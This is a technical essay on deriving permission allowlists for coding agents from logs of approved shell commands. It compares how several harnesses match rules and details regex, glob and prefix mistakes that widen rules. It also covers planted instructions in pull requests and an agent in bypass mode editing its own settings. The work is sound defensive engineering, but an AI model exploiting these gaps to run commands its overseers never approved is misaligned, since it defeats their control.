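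A rule's scope can be one project or everything the user does. When a user saves a rule from a prompt, Claude Code stores it in a local settings file for the repository, while Codex stores it in the user's own settings, which apply to every project. Project scope is much better for `npm test`, since each project defines its own test script. It also suits `gh pr view 7888`, because that number refers to a different pull request in another repository. User scope suits the few commands that do the same thing everywhere.

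A rule can also go into a settings file that the whole team shares. Both harnesses apply allow rules from such a file only after the user trusts the project, so downloading a repository doesn't immediately grant new permissions. Joshi goes further and recommends saving permissions only where the model can't write in any mode. Claude Code doesn't fully meet that standard, because in bypass mode the agent can edit the settings folder without asking for approval. Anyone who uses that mode should check the allowlist for rules they didn't add.

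In Claude Code, the user also has to add the exact rule for `npm test` by hand, because the prompt only offers to save the wider rule `npm test *`.

### An invented example

Suppose a team works on one repository with JavaScript and Python code. After splitting and cleaning the log, they have 400 commands that a person approved at a prompt over 20 sessions. These figures are invented.

| Command | Approvals | Strings seen only once |
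|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | 110 | 0 |
| `npm run lint` | 70 | 0 |
| `npm run build` | 50 | 0 |
| `gh pr view` with a number | 60 | 28 |
| `pytest` on one file | 50 | 10 |
| `git push` to a branch | 20 | 7 |
| Unrelated commands | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 85 |

`npm run lint` checks the code's style, `npm run build` prepares the program for release, and `pytest` runs Python tests. The three npm commands never vary, so three exact rules cover 230 of the 400 approvals, or 57.5%. If the team had written each rule after its command was first approved, they would have avoided 227 prompts, and the average session would have had between eight and nine instead of 20.

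Further exact rules add much less coverage. Apart from the npm commands, 85 approvals are for strings that occur only once and 85 are for strings that occur at least twice. There are at most 42 of these repeated strings, and rules for all of them would raise coverage of the existing log to 315 approvals, or 78.75%. Many of those rules would have no further use. For example, `gh pr view 7888` stops being useful soon after the team finishes with that code change.

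### How often the next command will be new

Coverage of an old log is a flattering measure, since the rules come from the same commands they are tested on. It would be more useful to know how often the agent will propose something that isn't in the log at all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple estimate for this kind of problem while breaking German ciphers. With N observations, of which n₁ are items seen exactly once,

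chance that the next item is new ≈ n₁ / N

Here that is 85 / 400, or about 21%. Even if the team wrote an exact rule for every string in the log (up to 130 rules), roughly one in five later commands would still trigger a prompt.

This works because each command in the log can be removed and treated as the next one to arrive. It counts as new if its string occurs nowhere else in the log. Of the 400 commands, 85 are new by this test, because each was logged only once. Of these, 45 are variants of the `gh`, `pytest` and `git push` commands, and 40 are unrelated to any other command. The estimated chance that the next command is a new variant is therefore about 11% (45/400), and the chance that it is unrelated to anything in the log is 10% (40/400).

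The estimate covers only commands that a person would approve, because the example leaves out refusals. It also assumes that commands are independent draws from an unchanging mix, which isn't true of agents. An agent fixing a bug may run `pytest` on the same file six times in an hour and never again. Those six runs add nothing to n₁, so the command looks like an established habit, even though the next bug will probably involve another file.

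*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how large the error can be, using a sequence in which each item has a 99% chance of repeating the previous one and a 1% chance of being drawn again from a very large set. The Good-Turing estimate then averages at most 1%, yet a fresh draw from the set would be new at least 75% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily fix the error.

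Their solution is to remove the neighbouring observations as well before checking whether an item is new. In an agent's log, the natural group of neighbours is the session. For each command, the team would set aside the whole session it came from and look for the same string in the other 19. The result estimates the share of the next session's commands that the current log would not cover, which is closer to what someone updating the rules between sessions wants to know.

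In the invented example, the estimate depends on how the repeated strings are spread across sessions. If each occurs in at least two sessions, the estimate stays at 21%. If each `gh`, `pytest` and `git push` string repeats only within a single session, those 85 approvals also count as new, and the estimate doubles to 42.5%. Telling the two cases apart requires a log with session identifiers.

Clustering also makes the estimate less certain. The error that Pananjady and colleagues derive for their method depends on the number of observations divided by how long the sequence's earlier state keeps affecting later commands. If that effect lasts about one session, the 400 commands may provide little more information than 20 independent ones. No version of the estimate accounts for changes in the work, so a team that starts a new project or switches models should expect more unfamiliar commands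 than an estimate from its old log would suggest.

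## Deciding when the data justify a wider rule

In the invented example, about one in five later commands would match no exact rule, and just over half of those (45 of 85) would be new variants of `gh pr view`, `pytest` or `git push`. A wider rule can cover a pull request that nobody has opened yet, which exact rules can't. But it also allows commands that nobody has reviewed, and a log of past approvals contains no information about those.

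### A procedure for widening

The decision takes five steps:

1. Group logged commands that differ in only one place.
2. Describe the varying part as narrowly as the examples allow, such as "a number".
3. List what the wider rule would newly admit.
4. Judge the worst command on that list.
5. Decide whether to widen the rule, keep exact rules or always ask.

Commands are easiest to group when they are treated as lists of arguments. Two commands belong together if they have the same number of arguments and differ in only one. `git push origin login-fix` and `git push origin search-page` differ in the branch, while `git push backup login-fix` differs from the first in the destination. If both the branch and the destination vary within a group, each needs a separate judgement.

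Listing the new commands takes the most work, because a wide rule usually admits endless strings. In practice the list consists of kinds of command: more values of the type already in the log, values of other types, and extra options. The command's manual covers most of these. In the earlier notation, the list is

D = L(wide rule) minus the commands already reviewed

The fourth step is to find the command in D that would do the most harm, even if it is rare in ordinary work, because planted instructions could lead the agent to propose it.

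In the `gh pr view` family, only the pull request number varies. A rule that accepts any number would also let the agent view every other pull request in the repository. The command displays a pull request and can't change it, so the worst case is probably that the agent reads a description in which a stranger has planted instructions. That is a real concern in a public repository, but any command the agent tries as a result still has to pass the other rules. The team adopts the wider rule, which replaces up to 44 exact ones and raises coverage of the log from 230 to 290 of the 400 approvals, or 72.5%.

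The team has to judge the rule it can actually write, which may be broader than the one it wants. In Claude Code the nearest rule is `gh pr view *`, which also allows options, including one that selects a different repository. The team may accept this because the command still only displays information with those options. It shouldn't accept an equally loose rule for a command like `find`, which has an option that deletes files.

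`pytest` needs separate treatment because it executes project code. The part that varies is the name of a test file, which doesn't limit what the file does, and the agent may have just written that file. An exact rule for one test file has the same weakness, as does the team's existing rule for `npm test`. The team therefore has to decide whether code the agent has edited may run without a prompt. If it may, perhaps because a sandbox confines the tests, a rule for any test file in the repository adds little risk. If not, the team should reconsider the `npm test` rule too. In both cases, any `pytest` rule should exclude extra options, since some of them load code from elsewhere.

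`git push` stays on ask. Allowing any branch name is riskier than allowing any number, because one branch may be a private draft and another may feed the live website. A push also sends data off the machine, so deleting the local copy doesn't undo it. The 20 approvals amount to one prompt per session, which is a minor interruption. An explicit ask rule is safer than leaving `git push` off the list because, for the forms of the command it matches, it overrides any allow rule that someone adds later.

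| Allow rules | Approvals covered | Coverage | Prompts left per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three exact npm rules | 230 | 57.5% | 8.5 |
| Also `gh pr view` with any number | 290 | 72.5% | 5.5 |
| Also `pytest` on any test file, if the team accepts it | 340 | 85% | 3 |

### What sixty approvals can show

The team approved `gh pr view` 60 times and never refused it, which sounds like good evidence that the family is safe. It is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the person at the prompt would refuse a share p of the commands in this family. The chance that n independent commands all get approval is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

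(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that haven't appeared in a trial. With 60 approvals, the exact bound is 4.9%, and 3/60 gives 5%. So if the person would refuse almost one command in twenty, a log of 60 straight approvals would still occur about 5% of the time.

The formula assumes that the commands are independent, but an agent working on one pull request may view it five times in an afternoon. Suppose the 60 approvals came from 15 of the 20 sessions. If the approvals within each session are one decision repeated, the team has only 15 independent observations. The bound then rises to 18%, and it applies to the share of sessions that would contain a refusal. The most sensible figure lies between 4.9% and 18%, and is closer to 18% the more alike the commands within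 a session are.

| Independent observations, no refusals | 95% upper bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that at most 0.1% of commands are unwanted takes about 3,000 approvals. At three uses of `gh pr view` per session, the team would need 1,000 sessions to collect them, even if every approval counted as independent. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the harm an unwanted command could do. One in a thousand is acceptable if the command only displays the wrong pull request, but not if it deletes a database.

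The bound also applies only to how often reviewers refuse commands, and people miss dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Sixty approvals still allow a refusal rate of 4.9%, and if the team's reviewers were no more alert than those testers, that rate would be consistent with about 36% of the commands being dangerous (4.9 / 13.6).

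The bound also doesn't cover kinds of command that the log doesn't contain. None of the 60 approved commands selected another repository, so n is zero for that option and the formula gives an upper bound of 100%. This matters most for the commands that only the wider rule would admit, since many of them are new in kind as well as in spelling.

Approval counts therefore help identify which rules are worth widening, but judging whether a wider rule is safe requires analyzing what the command can do. The 60 approvals are a good reason to expect that a wider `gh pr view` rule will save about three prompts per session. The reason to think the rule is safe is that the command only displays information, which was just as true after five approvals. A push could still do harm even after 3,000 earlier pushes had been approved.

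### Learning from approvals alone

There is also a theoretical limit on what a team can learn from approvals, however many it collects. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees examples from an unknown set of strings, one at a time, and guesses the set after each. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right set. Gold showed that if a class of sets includes every finite set and at least one infinite set, no learner can succeed on every set in the class from positive examples alone. The regular languages, which are the sets that regular expressions describe, form such a class.

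The argument works even for a single slot in a command. Suppose the true policy is either some finite list of pull request numbers or "any number". An opponent shows the learner only 7888 until it guesses {7888}, which it eventually must, since that list might be the whole policy. The opponent then adds 7891, waits for the guess {7888, 7891}, and continues through all the numbers. If the policy was "any number", the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that guesses "any number" early avoids this problem but fails whenever the policy is a list, because every further example from the list also fits the wider guess.

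Development teams don't need their rules to converge in Gold's sense, but the asymmetry central to his argument matters in practice. An approval can show that a rule is too narrow, when the approved command is a variant the rule doesn't cover, but no number of approvals can show that a rule is too wide.

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can succeed if it considers only certain kinds of set. Her patterns consist of fixed symbols and variables, and each variable stands for any non-empty text. A pattern can't be longer than the strings it produces, so only finitely many patterns fit any one example (apart from renaming the variables). The learner picks a pattern that covers every example so far and that no narrower pattern could replace. If the guess is wrong, a later example will fall outside it, and because there are finitely many candidates, the learner can guess wrong only finitely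 many times.

If each argument counts as one symbol, `gh pr view 7888` and `gh pr view 7891` are enough to produce the pattern `gh pr view x`. If each character counts as a symbol, the narrowest pattern keeps the shared digits `78` and misses pull request 7900. The log doesn't show which treatment is right.

Angluin's learner also succeeds only when the true policy is one of its patterns. The x in a pattern stands for any text, including options. If the team wants to allow only numbers, the learner produces a rule that is too wide, and no example reveals the mistake. Somebody has to decide beforehand what kinds of slot are possible, so the procedure asks a person to describe the varying part.

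A single refusal can rule out a wide rule that is consistent with any number of approvals. If a teammate refuses to let the agent view a pull request in another repository, `gh pr view *` is too wide for that team. Gold showed that a learner can identify any regular language from positive and negative examples. The learner can try possible rules in order of complexity and discard each one that misses an approved string or admits a refused one.

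Refusals are scarce. Kiro's users refused 2.9% of requests, and at that rate 400 approvals would come with about 12 refusals across all command families. Some of those would reflect bad timing rather than a bad command. Whoever writes the policy can partly make up for the shortage by listing commands that a proposed rule must never allow.

### Older tools that turn logs into rules

The same choice between exact and general rules has existed in operating systems for years. AppArmor, a security system for Linux, confines each program to the files and privileges listed in its profile. According to its manual page, AppArmor's `aa-logprof` tool reads the log, finds accesses that the profile doesn't cover, and suggests additions. For a file, the suggestions include the literal path and sometimes one or more globs. The user can also widen the selected path one step at a time by pressing a key. Three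 presses turn `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/baz.gif` into `/usr/share/themes/**`, which covers everything below the `themes` directory.

The tool lists the literal path beside the globs so that the user can see the choice, but its default leans towards wider rules. It preselects the shortest glob if it has any to suggest, and the literal path otherwise. One logged access is enough to produce the suggestion. The globs come from a table in a configuration file, which AppArmor's *LOGPROF.CONF* describes, so someone chose these generalisations before the access happened. When the user accepts a glob, the tool deletes the narrower entries that it covers, which keeps the profile short but makes the rule harder to narrow later.

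Step-by-step widening would be riskier for commands than for file paths. Widening a file path only adds to the files the agent can read, but widening a command can remove the word that determines what the command does. Starting from `gh pr view 7888`, the same key would produce `gh pr view *`, then `gh pr *`, then `gh *`. The second press would let the agent merge pull requests into the main code as well as read them.

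App Control, the Windows system for restricting which programs may run, offers a better model in one respect. In audit mode, it lets a program run that the policy would have blocked and records the event. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* explains how an administrator turns these records into rules at a chosen level. The narrowest level is a file hash, a number calculated from the file's exact contents. Hash rules go out of date quickly. Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create*, a guide to the related system AppLocker, notes that the administrator must update such a rule whenever a new version of the file comes out. An exact rule for `gh pr view 7888` also goes out of date quickly.

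The wider levels depend on the publisher's digital signature, which stays valid across versions and is hard for anyone else to forge. A publisher rule therefore groups programs by who made them, which is a meaningful basis for a wider rule. The text of a command doesn't prove who wrote the code it runs. For example, `npm test` looks the same whether a colleague or the agent wrote the test script.

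Microsoft's example generates rules from a file's publisher details, or from its hash where it can't use those. The resulting rules may be more specific than the administrator wants, in which case the page suggests running the conversion again at another level. It also tells the administrator to check that the new policy contains only rules for wanted programs before merging it. This check is essential because audit mode records what ran, whether or not anyone approved it.

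### Measuring excess and missing permissions

Researchers who extract access policies from logs, a field known as policy mining, have tried to put numbers on this trade-off. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, start from the observation that a log gives only a lower bound on what people may do. They compare the permissions in a proposed policy with those in the log. Over-assignments are permissions that the policy grants but the log doesn't contain, and under-assignments are permissions in the log that the policy doesn't grant. Their algorithm looks for rules that minimise

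size of the policy + wₒ × over-assignments per user + wᵤ × under-assignments, weighted by frequency

The weights wₒ and wᵤ let an administrator say how bad each kind of error is. The algorithm takes one logged permission as a seed and generalises it by replacing specific values with relationships. It then merges and simplifies the resulting rules.

An example from the paper shows why some over-assignments are desirable. In a university's log, a lecturer adds and reads scores in a course's gradebook, and a teaching assistant on the same course adds a score. The algorithm produces a rule that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. The log has no record of the assistant reading a score, so that permission counts as an over-assignment, but the university's real policy did allow it. An over-assignment is a permission without evidence, which is different from an over-allow.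 The algorithm found the right rule because it had data about who teaches what, and a command log rarely contains anything as informative.

Xu and Stoller also allow for noise, meaning logged actions that nobody should have been able to take. Their method can leave out permissions that appear only in low-quality rules and report them as suspicious. That is a reason to keep rare approvals in a command log off the allowlist, even when they fit a pattern. Xu and Stoller tested the method only on artificial logs that they generated from known policies.

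Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, used a real log. It held 4.7 million events from 38 people at a software company that used Amazon's cloud over 16 months. The algorithm built a policy from one period, usually 30 days, and the researchers scored it on the period that followed. This avoids the flattery of testing rules on the log they came from. They used two measures:

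- the share of later actions that the policy would have allowed, which falls when permissions are missing
- the share of unused permissions that the policy granted anyway, which rises when permissions are excessive

The mined rules did better on both coverage and excess permissions than a simpler method that granted each role the permissions it had used. With 30 days of data, they could allow more of the actions people later needed than the simpler method could with 120 days. Longer observation generally improved coverage but increased excess permissions.

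A low percentage of excess permissions can still be a large number. The main experiments involved about 510 million possible combinations of user, action and circumstances, and one setting near the strict end of the range granted about 5% of the unused combinations, or roughly 25 million. The measure of excess also counts each combination equally, whether it allows listing files or deleting an account.

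The problem is worse for commands, because a glob can match infinitely many strings and a percentage of an infinite set means little. Sanders and Yue had this problem with file names and counted only the names that appeared in one of the two periods. A team could do something similar by scoring a proposed rule on the commands the agent proposes next. This would measure needless prompts well, but measuring over-allows would also require someone to judge the harm of unfamiliar commands, including those the agent hasn't proposed yet.

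*Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, a paper by Amazon researchers, describes a method for narrowing cloud policies that are too wide, rather than widening narrow ones. It assumes that a policy should allow only the permissions people have used. That assumption suits a mature system that has already used most of the permissions it needs, but it would return a coding agent's allowlist to exact matches.

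### Predicting what a person would approve

A newer approach predicts each decision from earlier ones instead of applying a rule. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether they would let an AI assistant share specific data with specific tools, such as a passport number with a travel service. They then trained a system to predict the answers, combining a language model given the person's earlier decisions with a second model that searched for people who had decided similarly.

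The system was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a program that allowed every request, since people had allowed that share of the test data. The system would also have allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had denied, or about 350 of 2,319. When limited to its most confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

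The system's predictions were 66.9% accurate when it had only information about a person's background and attitudes, and 77.7% accurate once it had their decisions on one to four earlier queries. It did poorly for people whose answers varied by topic, with 49% accuracy for one participant who shared freely in some areas and refused in others. The test data included only firm answers ("always share" or "never share"), which are probably easier to predict than hesitant ones.

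These results concern data sharing and may not carry over to commands. People are the best authority on whether they want to share their own passport number, so predicting their answer is the right goal. Whether `git push` will damage the live website is a question of fact, and the person at the prompt may get it wrong. A perfect predictor of past clicks would reproduce those mistakes, including approvals given out of fatigue. It could still help rank the command families that a person should consider widening, or flag requests that the person would normally refuse.

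### When more than one rule would work

Frequent use doesn't show that the agent needs a command, either. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, test necessity by experiment. They run an agent's task in a sandbox with a tool available, reset everything, and run it again with the tool removed. The tool's necessity is the difference in the probability of success:

necessity = Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without it)

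Across 325 benchmark tasks and 160 tools, their method cut the tools available in each role by 78.3%, and agents still completed 78.2% of the tasks. The experiment removed whole tools, not shell commands, but a team could use the same idea. Before widening the rule for a command family, it could block that family in a disposable container and see whether the agent finishes its usual tasks with commands already on the list.

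Whether a task needs a command depends on which other commands are available. If either of two commands would do the job, each looks unnecessary when removed alone, but removing both makes the task fail. The team then has to choose which one to allow, and there may be no single narrowest choice.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often a task has more than one minimal choice of permissions in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. A permission is minimal for a task if no other sufficient permission, or set of permissions, allows strictly less. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had at least two minimal choices, compared with 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these aren't rates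 for agents in real use.

In one of Xu's examples, either of two permissions is enough to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The first allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The second allows 565, but only 61 of them change something. Someone worried about leaks might prefer the first, and someone worried about damage might prefer the second. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

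Language models don't reliably choose the permission that grants the least extra authority. Xu asked six of them to do so from a mixture of minimal and larger permissions. They chose a minimal permission in 99.0% of decisions, but in 22.1% they chose one that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures, which count operations, changes, services and administrative access.

Command rules can face the same problem. Suppose every logged `pytest` command names a file in `tests/api` and has no options. A rule allowing any test file without options would cover the log, and so would a rule allowing files in `tests/api` with or without options. Each rule allows commands that the other doesn't. Unlike users of Microsoft's or Google's permissions, the team writes its own rules, so it can combine both limits if the harness's pattern language is precise enough.

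Sometimes the choice is which facts a rule should check. In *Compiling Sufficient Governance Context from Declared Losses and Reachable States*, Besanson (2026) built an artificial model of an agent that works on code and cloud systems, and searched for the smallest sets of facts that determine whether an action is permissible. There were two such sets, which worked equally well. Each contained the same six facts plus either the branch or the environment. Besanson's reimplementation of a policy-mining method from Xu and Stoller (2015) found one of these sets.

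The equivalence holds only for the situations in Besanson's model. If the team in the example wanted to relax its ask rule for `git push`, it could likewise check either the branch name or the system that the push will update. The two checks give the same answer as long as each branch always feeds the same system. If someone changes that arrangement, a rule based on branch names could start allowing pushes to the live website, and the old approval log would not show the change.

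## Choosing between prefixes, globs and regular expressions

The team in the invented example wants its agent to view any pull request by number and to ask before doing anything else with `gh`. Whether the team can write that rule depends on the harness. Codex compares words, Claude Code compares text with optional wildcards, and Zed uses regular expressions, so a rule written for the same purpose can allow more commands in one product than in another.

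### Five rules and nine commands

The table shows the results of checking five rules against nine commands. In a regex, `[0-9]+` means one or more digits, and the anchors `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the text. The Codex prefix `["gh", "pr", "view"]` and the Claude Code glob `gh pr view *` share the "Word prefix" column because they give the same results here.

| Command | Exact rule for `gh pr view 7888` | Regex `^gh pr view [0-9]+$` | Regex `gh pr view [0-9]+` | Word prefix, or `gh pr view *` | `gh pr view*` |
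|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `gh pr view 7889` | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `gh pr view 7888 --json title` | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `gh pr view 7888 --web` | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `gh pr view --repo other/project 7888` | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| `gh pr list` | no | no | no | no | no |
| `gh pr merge 7888` | no | no | no | no | no |
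| `gh pr viewer 1` | no | no | no | no | yes |
| `gh --repo x pr view 7888` | no | no | no | no | no |
| Matches | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Several of the extra matches are welcome. Pull request 7889 is the reason for widening the rule, and `--json title` only prints the title as JSON. `--web` opens the page in a browser on the developer's machine, which is more a nuisance than a danger.

`--repo` needs more thought because it selects another repository, which may be a private one that belongs to another client. A team that works only on its own code may not mind, but a contractor with access to five companies' repositories probably should.

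The pattern `gh pr view*` matches `gh pr viewer 1`, which does nothing today because `gh` has no such subcommand. But it would also match any subcommand added later whose name begins with "view", and this extra breadth has no benefit.

All five rules exclude the merge, the dangerous command on the list, because they all require the word `view`. The shorter glob `gh pr *` would match eight of the nine commands, including the merge.

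The totals are a poor guide to how wide a rule is. The regex without anchors matches four of the test commands and the word prefix matches five, yet the regex is much looser. It accepts any command that contains `gh pr view` followed by a space and a digit, whatever program the command starts. The totals don't show this because all nine test commands start `gh`.

The team wants the two-command regex, but command rules in Claude Code and Codex can't match "any number". In Codex, the team can only list the numbers individually. In Claude Code, it can write a hook that checks the complete command text and returns "allow" if it matches. Matching deny and ask rules still apply, whatever the hook returns.

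### Prefixes over an argument list

Codex splits a command into a list of arguments before checking it against the rules, so extra spaces between words can't cause a mismatch as they can with an exact text rule. Each word has to match in full, so a rule for `view` doesn't match `viewer`. The flexible patterns in Agentforce Vibes have a similar limit. According to Salesforce, `git checkout ...` covers `git checkout main` but not `git checkoutfoo`.

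Each position in a Codex pattern holds either one word or a list of permitted words. The pattern `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]` allows two subcommands and would match six of the nine commands in the table. Lists make it easy to widen a rule by one known value at a time.

When a rule has lists in two places, Codex accepts every combination of their entries. Suppose the log contains `gh pr view` and `gh issue close`, and someone combines them into `["gh", ["pr", "issue"], ["view", "close"]]`. This rule admits four combinations, and one of the two new ones is `gh pr close`, which closes a colleague's pull request. Writing two separate rules avoids this and takes only one more line.

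OpenAI documents no way for the pattern to mark the end of a command, so a longer command always matches if its first words do. Even the full-length prefix `["gh", "pr", "view", "7888"]`, the closest Codex has to an exact rule, matches three of the nine commands, because `--json title` and `--web` come after the number.

An unexpected match is also riskier in Codex than in most harnesses, because `allow` runs the command without a prompt and outside the sandbox. A command with an argument nobody anticipated therefore gets network and file access that the sandbox would have blocked. Joshi describes a stricter option, in which a saved approval to leave the sandbox covers only the byte-identical command. The user then sees another prompt whenever a host name or wrapper changes.

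Prefixes also depend on word position. OpenAI gives `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` as a command that the prefix `gh pr view` misses, because the option comes before `view`. A user tired of the resulting prompt might shorten the prefix to `gh pr`, but that would also allow `gh pr merge`. It is much better to add a second prefix, `gh pr --repo openai/codex view`.

### Where the asterisk stands

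In a Claude Code rule, `*` stands for any text, including spaces, so it can cover a file name alone or a file name and four options. Claude Code matches everything before the first `*` as written, and those words limit the rule. Anthropic advises putting the `*` after the subcommand, the word that determines what the program does.

In Claude Code, a wildcard meant to cover options before the subcommand can also match any subcommand. Suppose someone writes `gh * 7888` to allow `gh pr view 7888` with or without `--repo` before the subcommand. That rule matches four of the nine commands, including `gh pr merge 7888`.

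An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `git * main` in a sample allow list and explained that it matched both `git merge main` and `git push origin main`. The sample relied on a separate deny rule to block `git push`. The current documentation uses `git * main` as its example of what to avoid, and Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules of this form. Anthropic points out that the `*` also matches any options before the subcommand, including one that makes git run a program the caller chooses.

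The earlier sample list also had `* --version`. The `*` stands for the program name, so the rule is safe only if `--version` is harmless in every program on the machine.

Fixed text after a wildcard gives less protection than it appears to, because it only restricts how the command ends. In `gh pr view * --json title`, the wildcard can match other options as well as a pull request number.

The space before a final `*` changes what a rule matches. `ls *` covers `ls -la` but not `lsof`, which is a different program, while `ls*` covers both. If the rule has no other wildcard, a final `*` after a space also covers the command without arguments, so `ls *` matches plain `ls`. Claude Code treats `ls:*` the same as `ls *` when the `:*` ends the rule. Anywhere else, the colon is an ordinary character, and the rule will probably never match anything.

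System administrators met the same problem in sudo, the Unix program that lets chosen users run particular commands with an administrator's rights. A `*` in the arguments of a sudo rule also matches spaces (Sudo, 2022), so a rule meant to let a user display any file in the log folder also let them display a second file from anywhere on the system.

Another rule in the same post uses a wide pattern to let a user change anyone's password, with an exception for the exact command that changes the administrator's. Adding an option after the administrator's name stopped the exception from matching, so the wide pattern allowed the command. Sudo's fix in both cases, available from version 1.9.10, is a regex anchored at both ends that allows only letters, digits and perhaps an underscore in between. An agent's allowlist should likewise describe what may vary, because anyone writing an exception to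 a wide rule has to anticipate every form of the command they want to block.

The meaning of `*` varies between harnesses. The command-line version of Junie uses prefixes and globs, and in JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist* a single `*` can't match a slash, but `**` can. Under those rules, `gh pr view *` matches four of the nine commands instead of five, because `other/project` contains a slash. That exclusion is lucky, because the rule comes from file paths, where a slash separates folders, and a slash in a command doesn't indicate danger. Anyone who copies a rule from one harness to another should check what `*` means in the new one.

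Tools also differ in which rule applies when several match. In Claude Code, Codex and Zed, a wide allow rule can't override a matching ask rule. Junie's command-line version checks its rules from top to bottom and uses the first that matches, so a broad `npm` allow rule placed above an ask rule for `npm install` overrides it. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, uses the matching rule with the highest priority number. Anyone widening an allow rule in Junie or Gemini CLI therefore needs to check which ask rules it would override.

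### Regular expressions

Of the three forms, only a regex can limit which characters appear in the variable part of a command. There are also more ways to make a mistake in a regex, and most of the common mistakes make the rule wider than intended.

**Anchors.** A regex can be used to find a match anywhere in a text or to match the whole text. An allow rule needs a full match. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a web page that should accept only letters and digits but, without anchors to tie the pattern to the start and end of the text, accepts any text containing at least one letter or digit.

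Zed looks for a match anywhere in the text, so users have to add `^` and `$` themselves if they want a pattern to match the whole text. Zed's sample pattern `^cargo\s+(build|test|check)` has the opening anchor but not the closing one, so it accepts any options after the subcommand and any longer word that begins with "build", "test" or "check". Accepting options may well be intended in a quick-start example, but readers can't tell from the pattern. The sample for web addresses, `github\.com`, has no anchors, so it accepts any address that contains "github.com", even if another site owns it.

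The sample regular expressions in JetBrains' *Action Allowlist*, which covers Junie inside JetBrains' code editors, use both start and end anchors. Writing both is a good habit, even in a harness where they are redundant because the pattern must match the whole command.

The effect of the anchors `^` and `$` depends on the text the harness tests the regex against. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI wraps the command in JSON, a text format for structured data, and tests the pattern against the JSON. Its field for command patterns already ties the pattern to the start of the command, but a `^` or `$` inside the pattern refers to the start or end of the whole JSON text. The team's rule `^gh pr view [0-9]+$` would therefore never match in Gemini CLI. In an allow rule, this mistake would only cause needless prompts, but a deny rule with it would block nothing.

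In a regular expression, `|` means "or", and it applies to more of the pattern than most people expect. The pattern `^gh pr view|gh pr list$` means "starts with `gh pr view`, or ends with `gh pr list`", so each half has only one anchor. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation* recommends putting parentheses around the alternatives. With them, `^gh pr (view [0-9]+|list)$` correctly matches three of the nine commands.

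In a regular expression, `\b` matches the edge of a word, but many people use it where they mean a space. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in the code editor VS Code, gives the rule `/^git (status|show\b.*)$/` to allow `git status` and commands starting with `git show`. Because a hyphen also marks the edge of a word, the rule allows `git show-ref` too. That subcommand is harmless because it only lists references, but other programs have subcommands where the part after the hyphen matters. Requiring a space or the end of the command after `show`, as in `show( .*)?$`, excludes hyphenated subcommands.

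An unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any single character, so a pattern for `github.com` also accepts domain names with another character in that position, which anyone could register. `\.` matches only a literal dot. JSON settings files need the backslash doubled, so Zed's users type `\\.`. Junie uses Java's regex language, which has a shortcut for longer stretches of fixed text. It treats everything between `\Q` and `\E` as plain characters, so `^\Qgit show \E` can't contain an unescaped special character by mistake.

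**Character classes.** Square brackets list the characters allowed in one position, or the characters forbidden there if the list begins with `^`. JetBrains matches one argument with `[^\s;&|<>@$]+`, which means one or more characters other than whitespace, shell operators, `@` and `$`. Putting this after `git show` limits the command to a single argument.

Such a class is a small denylist, and its author has to think of every character that could cause trouble. It also permits a hyphen, so the one argument may be an option. A class of permitted characters such as `[0-9]` avoids both problems. Joshi draws the same contrast for whole commands. A harness that uses a list of unsafe syntax allows anything new by default, whereas a small grammar of safe syntax makes it ask about anything new, which means more prompts.

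Two of JetBrains' other samples show how easy it is to get these patterns slightly wrong. One is meant to allow `git diff` with one argument or none, but its fixed text ends with a space, so the bare command `git diff` doesn't match. The user gets a needless prompt and will probably notice the mistake. The other allows all git commands by putting the restricted class first and `.*` after it. The class then restricts only the subcommand, and `.*` allows every character that the class excluded. Unless another check catches them, commands containing those characters run without a prompt to alert the user.

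In some regex languages, `$` matches both at the end of the text and just before a final newline. OpenSSF lists Python, PHP, Perl, Ruby and .NET among these. In JavaScript, Go and the Rust library that Zed uses, `$` matches only at the end of the text.

Sources disagree on whether `$` in Java also matches before a final newline. According to Oracle's documentation for Java 21, it does, while OpenSSF reports that it didn't in tests on several versions. But the published test called a function that requires the whole text to match, so the extra newline would have made it fail either way. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a harness searches for a match within the text. Junie's users can avoid the issue by ending their patterns with `\z`, which means the end of the text in every Java version.

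Letting `$` match before a trailing newline matters less for shell commands than for other input, because a newline after a complete command adds nothing to run. Multiline mode is riskier because `^` and `$` match at the start and end of every line, so the whole text passes if one line is acceptable. In Ruby, `^` and `$` always work this way.

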